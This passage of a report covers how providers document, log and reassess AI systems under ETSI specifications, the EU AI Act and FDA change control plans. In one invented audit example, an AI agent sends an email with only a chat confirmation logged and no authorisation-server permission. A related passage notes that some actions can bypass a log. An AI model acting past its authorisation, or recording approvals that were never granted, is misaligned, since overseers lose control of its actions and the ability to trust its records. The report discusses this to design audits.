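The plan also doesn't address why the data changed. If prices had started arriving in cents instead of euros, the PSI would rise, and retraining would fit the model to the faulty data. A record of the cause and the evidence for it should therefore come before the plan.

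Other gaps make the 0.27 hard to interpret. The report does not say whether the figure describes one of the system's many inputs, the worst of them or an average. It also does not give the bins or sample sizes, which strongly affect the PSI. The three-day rule appears only in the finding, so a reader cannot tell whether a single day above the limit would have counted as a failure.

### What to keep from training and from operation

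A report can only link to evidence that somebody has stored. ETSI lists the artefacts that providers must document where they apply.

| From development and training | From operation |
|---|---|
| System, application and audit logs | The same logs from the live system |
| The trained model's parameters | The parameters actually loaded |
| Samples of training data, before and after processing | User inputs, outputs and intermediate data |
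| Configuration files | Configuration files |
| Test results | Accuracy, response times, throughput and error rates |
| Source code | Change logs covering updates, fixes and new features |
| Hyperparameters (the settings that control training) | Incident reports, security logs and certificates |

Several artefacts appear in both columns so that an investigator can compare what the provider tested with what it ran. The model's parameters alone would not be enough. When Anthropic's service sent requests to the wrong servers, for instance, the fault was in how the company ran the model, so an investigator would have needed the configuration files and routing logs.

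The lists are mostly technical. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes including decisions in the same record. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank later judges unsuitable. Investigators would need to know which model version, prompts and settings were live at the time. They would also need to know who approved the release, on what conditions, and whether anyone authorised an emergency change. Companies often scatter this information across configuration files, tracking tools and emails.

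Storing everything would be costly, intrude on users' privacy and make the useful records hard to find. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design for continuous auditing, therefore starts from the questions an auditor will ask. It draws on two projects, a government agency's system for extracting details from environmental permits and a platform for sharing health data. The agency's staff wanted to know how the system's confidence in each type of detail changed over time, which meant logging confidence values and version numbers. Users of the health platform asked whether it had checked for consent when collecting data, and which software libraries a particular study had used.

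From these projects they derived four requirements for auditing tools:

1. Identify the relevant records at each stage of the system's life.
2. Collect them flexibly, because components produce different formats and audits need different levels of detail.
3. Automate their collection, conversion and management.
4. Make them easy to analyse, including for auditors with little technical knowledge.

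In 2024 they knew of no set of tools that met all four. CABCA now covers much of the first and third by requiring the provider to name the evidence behind each measurement and to collect the results automatically. But evidence chosen for planned measurements may not be enough to answer unexpected questions after an incident. The bank's metrics, for example, might never use the prompt template, which an investigator would want immediately. A provider should therefore plan its logs around both its metrics and likely incidents.

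### Versions, timestamps and readers

TR 104 119, a companion technical report on documentation from ETSI (2025), separates documentation items from information elements. A documentation item is the subject being documented, such as a model, a dataset or a training process. Information elements are the details recorded about it, such as its intended purpose, the source of its data or its measured accuracy. When ACME retrains its forecaster, it can update the data period and test results without rewriting the whole file.

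The report recommends a matrix that links each requirement of the AI Act to the place in the file where the evidence appears, and a running record of significant changes. Many existing templates cover the training data well but include little about updates or monitoring. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) also found that existing templates do not cover the whole lifecycle, and it offers its own for data, models and applications. ETSI's approach still needs trials, and its *Documenting EU AI Act Compliance* asks companies for real high-risk systems and general-purpose models on which to validate it.

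The sample log entry in TR 104 119 contains a date and time, an input identifier, the decision "Approved" and a score of 0.87, but no model version. An investigator could infer the version by checking the time against the change log, but not during a staged release, when old and new versions run side by side. Each entry should therefore identify the model version and its configuration. It should also give the time zone, which the sample omits, so that investigators can line up logs from different servers.

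TS 104 008 requires version control for all artefacts and a link from every stored result to the assessment cycle and operationalization documents behind it. Suppose ACME raises its leak limit from 0.5% to 1% in September. A rate of 0.7% would fail in August and pass in October, even though the assistant had not changed. A reader who saw only the two results would wrongly conclude that the assistant had improved.

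Each timestamp also needs a label identifying the event it records. For an X-ray classifier, the date of the scan, the date of the confirmed diagnosis and the date of the assessment may be weeks apart. If the company groups results by assessment date, it may attribute an older release's errors to a new one.

Different readers receive different parts of the record:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
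|---|---|
| Provider | Everything, including design decisions and version history |
| Conformity assessment body | Links between requirements and evidence, test procedures, results and audit logs |
| Regulator | Conformity status, departures from accepted risk and links to legal requirements |
| Operator | Monitoring dashboards and alerts |
| Users and people affected | Public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety |

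A shorter report is easier to read, but it can leave out what the reader needs to judge the status. Annex A marks ACME's leak measurement as confidential, but not the metric. A customer might see the 0.3% and the 0.5% limit without learning how the software searched for leaks. ACME may have good reason to hide its search patterns, but it could publish the sample size and the detector's accuracy without revealing much.

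*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) concludes that giving auditors access to logs, code and model tests allows better assurance but increases the risk of exposing sensitive information. Its options for limiting this risk include tiered access, secure viewing rooms and permissions that expire. A certification body could use the same arrangements to check ACME's scan without copying it.

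### What a tamper-evident log can prove

ETSI calls for integrity checks so that readers can trust the origin of stored data. A common method is a hash chain. Software calculates a short code, or hash, for each log entry from the entry itself and the previous entry's code:

h(i) = H[h(i − 1) followed by r(i)]

Here r(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the resulting code. If someone alters entry 500, its code and every later code change. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the stored codes no longer match the recalculated ones.

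The company that runs the log can still change it undetected by rewriting entry 500 and recalculating every code after it. It can also delete the newest entries, because what remains is still a valid chain. *BioFirewall*, a 2026 design for screening AI-assisted genome writing, acknowledges this limit in its own log and therefore lets a verifier compare the log with a code and an entry count stored elsewhere. If an auditor holds the code for entry 1,000, the company can no longer alter or remove any of the first 1,000 entries unnoticed. It can still change later entries until it hands over the next code.

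Who holds the code matters most in a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's integrity checks for its cloud logs rely on trusting Amazon, so they would not help a customer in a dispute with Amazon. ACME's customers would have the same problem if ACME held the only copy of the codes.

Even checkpoints stored outside the system protect only what the system recorded. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, maintains that an auditor with the log and its checkpoints can verify completeness as well as integrity. That can be true of recorded entries, but not of an action that bypassed the log, because a verifier cannot check an event the system never stored, as *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes. That paper proposes withholding permission for an action until the record of that permission is safely stored. A broken log then stops the system from working,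 which might be acceptable for a payment but dangerous for an alert about a patient.

Another remedy is a second record that the AI system does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's policy requires permission from a separate authorisation server for each email with an attachment. The firm checks the agent's log against the records of that server and of the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through.

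| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The server granted permission for the same recipient and attachment that the gateway recorded | Meets the policy |
| B | The agent logged a user's confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete records contain no permission | Breaks the policy |
| C | The agent's entry lacks an identifier, and the firm has lost the server's records for that hour | Undecidable |

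Email B alone disproves the claim, although nobody tampered with the agent's log. To support the claim, the firm would need to match every relevant email in the gateway's records with a valid permission. ACME could similarly compare the number of replies its email system sent with the number in the assistant's log. A gap would show that the scan had missed some replies.

Nor does a hash chain make an entry true. If ACME's detector misses a leak, the log will faithfully preserve the wrong result.

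### Keeping evidence while protecting personal data

Logs are most useful when they contain exactly what people typed and what the system answered, but that text is often personal data. If ACME's scan detects a phone number in a log, ACME may want to keep the text containing the number as evidence of the privacy fault, which creates another copy of the leaked data. Under TR 104 119, providers whose logs contain personal data should document their legal basis for holding it, how they secure it and who may see it.

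ETSI lets the provider choose the storage period within the law, which sets minimum periods for some records. ACME keeps the evidence from its leak scan for 180 days, so it could delete the file behind the 1 August report at the end of January 2026. The report would remain, because ETSI requires lasting storage of results and reports. But a customer who discovered a leak in March would find a "pass" with a link to a missing file.

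ACME's forecaster keeps its evidence for 365 days. Keeping it longer would do little harm, because summary statistics about sales need not identify anyone, and several years of them would show whether a similar shift occurs every August.

*Mandato* proposes replacing sensitive values in a log with commitments. The software can combine a phone number with a long random value, hash the result and store only the hash. If a dispute arises, whoever kept the number and the random value can reveal them, and an auditor can check that they produce the same hash. Without the random value, an outsider could hash every possible phone number until one matched.

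Commitments also let a company delete personal data without breaking the hash chain, since the chain contains only the hashes. But once the company has deleted the number and the random value, nobody can prove what the entry referred to. Commitments don't help a reviewer find missed leaks either, because that requires reading the original text.

A practical compromise is to keep different evidence for different lengths of time. ACME could store a small random sample of full text under tight access controls, have reviewers check the detector's results within the 180 days, and then delete the text. It could keep the counts, error rates, software versions and reviewers' conclusions for longer. This would preserve good evidence about the overall leak rate, but ACME would not be able to investigate every complaint.

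### When old evidence stops counting

Intact evidence can still be out of date. Even if every hash matches, a test of last month's model may be weak evidence about this month's. An assurance case can help because it states why the evidence supports the claim. ACME's chain of identifiers shows that its limit is 0.5%, but an assurance case would have to explain why a rate below 0.5% protects customers well enough. TR 104 119 observes that such a case could in theory cover any documentation requirement, but that the reasoning may be highly subjective.

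The assurance case also needs updating. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product, stable evidence and changes managed by people, and that AI systems can violate all three assumptions. It recommends recording changes in assumptions and the events that invalidate evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a pattern for updates in which developers compare the new version with the old one, rerun regression tests and link the dated results to earlier versions. Under this pattern, ACME would replace the claim "the assistant rarely leaks personal data" with "version 1.5 leaks no more than version 1.4, which met the limit".

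Srivastava's *R-BED* adds an expiry date. Each piece of evidence has an entry in a register listing the exact configuration tested, the date, the owner, the uncertainty and a date for review. The entry also lists the components on which the evidence depends, such as the model, prompts, tools or data. The evidence loses its force when it expires or when one of those components changes enough, whichever happens first. The default response depends on the size of the change and the importance of the component:

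| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the system's existing authorisation only until a set deadline, and cannot justify new powers for the system. "Invalid" means the claim returns to "unresolved". If ACME replaced the language model in its assistant, the July leak rate would immediately stop counting as evidence. A small change to the prompt might require only a new scan, and a new colour scheme would have no effect.

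This is more practical than discarding all evidence after every update, but it works only if the company knows its system's dependencies. If Waymo had listed its prediction software as critical to its evidence about school buses, a major change to that software would have invalidated the evidence before the faulty release reached the road. But engineers who had overlooked the connection would also have left it out of the register. If an entry lists no dependencies, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch, but this rule doesn't cover an entry that lists some dependencies and omits the important one.

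Small changes can also add up unnoticed, as they can under CABCA, and *R-BED* leaves companies to set their own limit on the total. A supplier's unannounced update would not trigger a retest either, because the customer would not know about it. The expiry date is a backstop in both cases. Srivastava proposes these rules with illustrative default values and has not tested whether they lead to better decisions.

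*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies a similar idea automatically. It checks whether an AI tool that searches code for bugs is still reliable enough to approve or block software changes. The software accepts a test result only if its scope, configuration, origin, age and integrity match the current situation. If required evidence is missing or does not match, the verdict is "inconclusive", and the company's policy determines whether the change can go ahead.

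The experiment tested the software on stored results from 80 runs of one bug-finding tool, using two OpenAI models. When the active model changed from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, the software rejected the older model's results. After a policy change, it recalculated a single verdict in at most 1.1 milliseconds and 1,000 verdicts in 1.62 seconds. These times cover only the recalculation, not the additional time needed to rerun the bug-finding tool and collect fresh evidence. The experiment did not measure whether the verdicts correctly identified when the tool had become unreliable.

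## The EU AI Act: which changes require a new assessment

Under the *R-BED* proposal, each company decides which changes invalidate its evidence, but the EU AI Act makes part of that decision a legal matter. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but not after a change that its provider planned and assessed before release. The rule concerns changes to the system itself, so if a model gets worse only because its patients or customers have changed, the provider has to correct it but does not automatically need a new assessment. In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

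### Which systems need an assessment

The Act requires conformity assessments only for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or grading students. Others are high-risk because they are a regulated product, such as a medical device, or part of one. This second category applies only if the AI matters for safety and product law requires an outside body to assess the product. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the European Commission consulted on guidelines for this classification in May and June 2026.

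| System | Position under the Act | When high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis model or X-ray classifier | High-risk if EU device law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car | Left mostly to vehicle law | When the EU amends that law |
| General-purpose chatbot | Not high-risk unless someone gives it a high-risk purpose | Depends on the purpose |

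*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of employment systems use internal control, which means they assess themselves without involving an outsider. The provider of a recruitment tool therefore decides whether a change is substantial and, if it is, carries out the new assessment. Authorities can challenge the decision later, but only if they learn about the change.

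### What makes a modification substantial

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition in Article 3(23), which the 2026 amendments left alone. It covers changes after release and combines three conditions:

substantial modification = unplanned change AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

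A change is unplanned if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. Compliance means meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

The word "affected" is hard to interpret. If it covered only changes that break a requirement, a provider could skip the new assessment whenever it believed the system still complied, even though the assessment is supposed to test that belief. If it covered every change in accuracy, almost any update would count. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests asking whether a change creates new or greater risks, or significantly alters performance, bias or robustness. Schnurr wrote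 the paper for CERRE, a research centre on regulation, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how broadly regulators read the term.

The Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, which Schnurr uses for comparison, takes a similar approach. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and calls for new protective measures. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect, so a new assessment can be much less work than the first. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the AI Act's own definition.

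Article 43(4) explicitly applies the exception for planned changes to systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also describe how it will keep the system compliant as it changes. The US Food and Drug Administration authorises plans with a similar purpose for medical devices.

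### A planned retraining

One of Schnurr's examples is a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs at a retailer. Suppose it learns every month from the previous year's applications and from recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. To check it, experienced recruiters read a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's ranking. The vendor then counts how many of the applicants the recruiters considered suitable were on the tool's shortlist.

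The vendor's technical documentation allows monthly retraining on the same kind of data, as long as the tool shortlists at least 85% of suitable applicants overall and 80% in each age group. The vendor tests every version before release and keeps the old one if the new one fails. In March, retraining raises the overall share from 86% to 88%, with 86% among applicants over 50. The changes to the tool and its accuracy are within what the documentation allows, so the vendor doesn't need a new assessment.

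The exception depends on the plan having definite limits. If a plan allowed any "improvement to the model", the vendor could treat nearly every update as planned. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan should require more evidence at the start, because the vendor has to show that the tool would comply anywhere within the limits. But the vendor assesses itself, so no outsider has to check that evidence before release. Fixed minimum levels are safer than limits on each month's change, because small changes can add up.

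A vendor whose tool does not learn in use can plan updates too, because the general definition also excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. The vendor could, for example, specify yearly retraining and the tests each new version must pass.

### An unplanned drop in accuracy for one group

By September, the tool shortlists only 70% of suitable applicants over 50. The overall figure is still about 88%, because this group makes up a tenth of suitable applicants and the share for everyone else has risen from 88% to 90%. The check before release missed the problem because its sample contained only 20 suitable applicants over 50. A tool that shortlists 70% of them would still reach the 80% limit in about 24% of samples that small.

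Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends on why the figure fell.

| Cause | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The tool learned to rank older applicants lower | Probably, because learning changed the tool beyond the planned limits and affected its compliance |
| Older applicants began applying through a website that leaves out part of their work history, while the tool stayed the same | Probably not, because the inputs changed and the system did not |
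| The retailer adjusted the scoring weights in the vendor's settings | Unclear, because it depends on whether the initial assessment covered those settings |

A feedback loop could produce the first cause. If the tool ranks older applicants slightly too low, recruiters interview fewer of them. The next version learns from those decisions and ranks older applicants even lower. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and to mitigate any that remain. For example, the vendor could show recruiters some randomly chosen applicants and give the recruiters' decisions on them more weight in training.

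The second cause is data drift, which the Act deals with through the duty to correct. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must bring it into compliance, disable it, withdraw it or recall it. By the same reasoning, the arrival of COVID-19 would not have been a substantial modification of Epic's sepsis model, but a provider covered by the Act would have had to check whether the alerts were still reliable.

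This can mean that a repair needs a new assessment even though the fault it fixes did not. If the vendor responds to the new website by redesigning how the tool reads work histories, it has made an unplanned change that affects accuracy. Going back to an earlier version would avoid a new assessment, but it would help only if the tool's own learning had caused the drop in accuracy. A vendor can prepare by including likely repairs in its plan, with the tests they must pass.

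### A new purpose

The retailer next uses the tool to decide which employees to promote, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. Annex III lists recruitment and promotion as separate uses, and the vendor assessed the tool only for ranking job applicants. In Schnurr's view, a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. A change of purpose is enough, even without a measured loss of accuracy.

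Since the retailer made the change, Article 25 makes it the provider of the modified tool. The retailer has to carry out the conformity assessment, write the documentation and set up monitoring, even though it only bought the software. The vendor is no longer the provider of that version but has to help the retailer. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also allow authorities to fine a vendor that refuses.

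Other changes are harder to classify, such as the retailer using the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level shop jobs. Schnurr considers such an expansion within a single listed use ambiguous and asks for guidance. There is a good argument that it counts as a new purpose here, because the vendor specified entry-level shop jobs and tested the tool on applicants for them. Good results in those tests are little evidence that the tool can rank applicants for other jobs, such as accountants.

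The vendor might also replace the language model inside the tool with a newer one. If this significantly changes accuracy and the initial assessment did not cover it, the change is probably substantial. The model's supplier may update the model without telling the vendor. Article 25(4) requires the supplier and the vendor to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply. A sensible vendor would use that agreement to demand notice of updates and time to test them.

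The vendor also cannot avoid an assessment by calling a release an experiment. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An A/B test on real applicants would therefore need another legal basis, such as the supervised route for real-world tests in Article 60.

### When a harmless update disturbs another system

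Schnurr also describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. On its own, this update is unlikely to count as a substantial modification.

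Suppose the second system sets sensitive alarms for patients whose estimated risk is above 10%. The update lowers some elderly patients' estimates from 12% to 8%, so these patients now get less sensitive alarms. The second system is unchanged, but its developers tested it with the old estimates, and it may now miss patients who are getting worse.

The definition of a substantial modification applies to one system at a time, so it doesn't settle who has to reassess the combination. Article 72 helps a little by requiring providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But the supplier of the first system may not know which other products the hospital has connected to it. The hospital is better placed to test the whole chain before accepting the update.

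### What the provider has to record and report

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release. The recruitment tool's logs should at least link each ranking to the version and settings that produced it.

The retention periods for logs and technical documentation differ greatly. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Under Article 18, it must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator who examines the tool two years after an applicant's rejection might therefore find a full description of the version in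 use at the time but no record of how it ranked the applicant.

ACME's storage period of 180 days would be slightly too short for the logs of a high-risk system, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days.

Post-market monitoring under Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which goes beyond logging, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and the risks. Some of the data will have to come from customers, because the recruitment vendor can see its tool's rankings but may not know whom the retailer hired or how well they did the job.

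Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights also count, so unlawful discrimination by the recruitment tool could qualify. The drop to 70% would not by itself prove a breach, because EU law allows some unequal effects on age groups if the employer can justify them. But no single rejected applicant could have noticed the pattern, so the authorities would probably learn of it only if the provider monitored each group.

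The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest dates run from when it becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

In many cases, a provider that built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This is particularly difficult with a tool that learns every month. The vendor should pause the retraining and save a copy of the faulty version, with its training data and settings, before correcting it.

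The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how to apply these rules. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

### Later deadlines and an optional monitoring template

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping to the original schedule risked a significant increase in costs.

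The Omnibus also changed the rules on monitoring plans, which every provider of a high-risk system must still include in its technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template instead, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

The EU argues that providers can design monitoring to suit their own organisation. The cases in earlier sections partly support this. A hospital may wait weeks for a diagnosis, while a sales forecaster learns within days whether a forecast was right. A driverless-car company should count encounters with school buses as well as crashes. A template detailed enough to fit one of these systems would fit the others poorly.

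Flexibility also lets a provider design a plan that hides problems. The recruitment vendor could monitor only the overall figure, which stayed at 88% while older applicants fared worse. Authorities would find it harder to compare two products if each vendor defined a suitable applicant differently, just as different definitions of sepsis produced different accuracy figures for the same model. Small vendors may also prefer a fixed form to the cost of designing and defending a plan.

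A short binding list of contents could have met most of these objections while letting providers choose their own metrics and limits. It could have required every plan to state how the provider determines the right answer, how many cases it checks, which groups it reports separately and what result leads to action. The voluntary template may cover the same points, but providers can lawfully ignore it if their monitoring meets the general duty in Article 72.

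### Do the monitoring and incident duties already apply?

Articles 72 and 73 appear to have taken effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, although sources differ on this. The Omnibus delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and most of the providers' duties. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of regulations, concludes that both articles became applicable on that date to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, and describes this as bringing the duties forward. The original Act had postponed the classification of such products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the Omnibus replaced that phrase with the narrower reference to Chapter III. By contrast,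 Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* omits both duties from its list of rules that authorities could enforce from then on.

The final text supports the view that neither article binds any provider yet. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk yet because Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections.

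Similarly, under Article 111(2), the Act as a whole applies to high-risk systems released before the delayed rules start only if their design changes significantly on or after the start date. The only exceptions to this rule are certain large EU databases, which have their own timetable. The delayed rules have not started yet, so no system now on the market can have met the condition.

The EU's plans for machinery fit this reading. The Commission has to copy the monitoring and incident duties into machinery law by 2 August 2028, which the EU chose to match the start of the relevant high-risk rules. Still, no provision explicitly delays the effect of Articles 72 and 73 until then, and a court could disagree. A provider that discovers a serious incident now should take legal advice and check its duties under other laws. For example, medical device makers already have to report serious incidents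 under EU device law.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) also creates a grace period with no general end date. A provider that lawfully released at least one unit before the high-risk rules started can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those rules, as long as the design stays unchanged. For example, if one hospital starts using an X-ray classifier in July 2028, the maker could sell the same design to hundreds of other hospitals in 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules. It would still have to comply with medical device law. Systems intended for public authorities must meet the high-risk rules by 2 August 2030.

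Exempting products released before the deadline avoids forcing useful ones off the market on a single day and spares customers from replacing systems they have just bought. But it also rewards vendors for releasing a product shortly before the deadline and then leaving it unchanged, because an improved version could bring the full set of duties.

For example, the recruitment vendor might develop a version in 2028 that misses half as many suitable older applicants. Releasing it could require the vendor to complete a conformity assessment, keep documentation for ten years and write a monitoring plan. Some vendors would release it anyway, because customers want better products and discrimination law applies to the old version too. Others might postpone it, especially if few customers would be likely to notice the difference. Old versions can remain in use for years even without this incentive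 to delay, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

The exemption also removes the monitoring duty where it could be most useful. An unaltered model can still get worse, as Kopanitsa's four hospital systems did, but under the grace period its provider would have no duty under Article 72 to check for this decline.

The Omnibus refers both to a design that "remains unchanged" and to a "significant change", so it is unclear whether a small update ends the exemption. A recital in the original Act, which explains the law but does not create duties, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Under that reading, providers could fix security flaws and minor faults without losing the exemption. But the definition of a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and exempt systems may never have had such an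 assessment under the Act.

The uncertainty is greatest for systems that keep learning. If the recruitment tool first went on sale in November 2027, its monthly retraining in 2028 could count as part of the original design or as a series of changes to it. The vendor could better argue that retraining was part of the design if it had recorded the training procedure and its limits before the deadline. The Commission could reduce the incentive to avoid updates by clarifying that narrow corrections, including those that reduce bias, do not end the exemption.

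### What following ETSI TS 104 008 proves in law

The AI Act does not require providers to use ETSI TS 104 008, and following it creates no legal presumption that a system complies. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) notes that harmonised standards published in the Official Journal give this presumption. The Commission can also adopt common specifications with the same effect. ETSI's document is a technical specification, not a harmonised standard or a common specification, so a provider that uses it still has to show how its evidence meets each requirement of the Act.

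The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the main standards for high-risk systems. Their drafts include prEN 18286 on quality management, prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18229-1, which covers logging. The quality management draft went out for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026 the EU was still citing delays to the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. ISO/IEC 42001 cannot take the place of these standards, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

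CABCA could still help a provider comply. The recruitment vendor could use it to check the 80% limit for each age group every month, store the results and open a corrective plan after a failure. These records would be useful evidence for Article 72 if the samples were large enough. But an authority could find that a tool with a "compliant" status broke the law.

The vendor would also have to distinguish a "significant" change, after which people must approve the CABCA method again, from a substantial modification, for which the Act requires a new conformity assessment. A new type of input data might require only the new approval if the vendor had planned for it. The operationalization specification could therefore include a check of whether each update falls within the changes described in the technical documentation. If an update does not, the software could block its release until someone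 with legal knowledge had decided whether the modification was substantial.

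## US medical device rules: approving changes in advance

The maker of an AI-enabled medical device normally needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and again before making a significant change. Needing authorisation for each significant change is awkward for AI, because a maker may want to retrain its model several times a year. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise specific changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Few AI devices have such a plan. A plan also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when a device becomes less accurate, and the FDA's records of adverse events and recalls are poorly suited to showing a loss of accuracy.

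### Why a maker might put off retraining

AI devices reach the US market by three routes. On the 510(k) route, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective testing in people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

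The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers most changes that affect safety or effectiveness, whether or not the effect is significant. Retraining is meant to affect effectiveness, so even an improvement can require a new submission.

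Suppose the maker of a chest X-ray classifier learns that it misses collapsed lungs on images from a new type of scanner. Retraining might fix this in a few weeks, but the maker would then have to prepare a submission and wait for a decision while hospitals kept using the worse version. The maker might reasonably save up several improvements for one submission, or not update the model at all.

The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that follows its authorised plan can introduce the planned changes without another submission. The EU's exception for planned changes has a similar purpose. However, the FDA reviews every plan, while some EU providers assess their own.

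### What goes into a plan

The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three parts:

- a **description of modifications**, which lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it
- a **modification protocol**, which explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance
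- an **impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

Most of the technical detail belongs in the protocol, which in the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. Test data should represent the device's intended patients and generally come from different sites than the training data. The maker should also show which test supports each planned change.

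The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The table gives examples based on the 2024 version.

| Planned change | Does it fit in a plan? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, with the same type of input | Yes, if the tests are adequate |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | Yes, if the tests are adequate |
| Adding a simple input, such as the patient's age | Possibly, because the FDA allows limited changes of this kind |
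| Supporting use in a subgroup of the original patients, after retraining on more of their data | Possibly |
| Specifying use with an additional device or component | Possibly, but the maker should ask the FDA first |
| Using the device for a new medical purpose | No |
| Making unspecified "improvements to the model" | No, because nobody can test them in advance |

The FDA also considers each device's risk, so it may accept a change to one device and refuse the same change to another.

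A plan has to state whether people or software will introduce each change. The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves, but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers limit how far an automatic update can go and discuss the plan with the agency before submitting it.

The plan also has to state whether every customer will get the same update. If a maker wants to tune its classifier separately for each hospital, the plan should explain which local conditions would justify a different version. Local tuning can improve accuracy, as the range of thresholds for the newer sepsis model suggests, but it also makes good results at one hospital weaker evidence about the version used at another.

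### What happens if the maker departs from the plan

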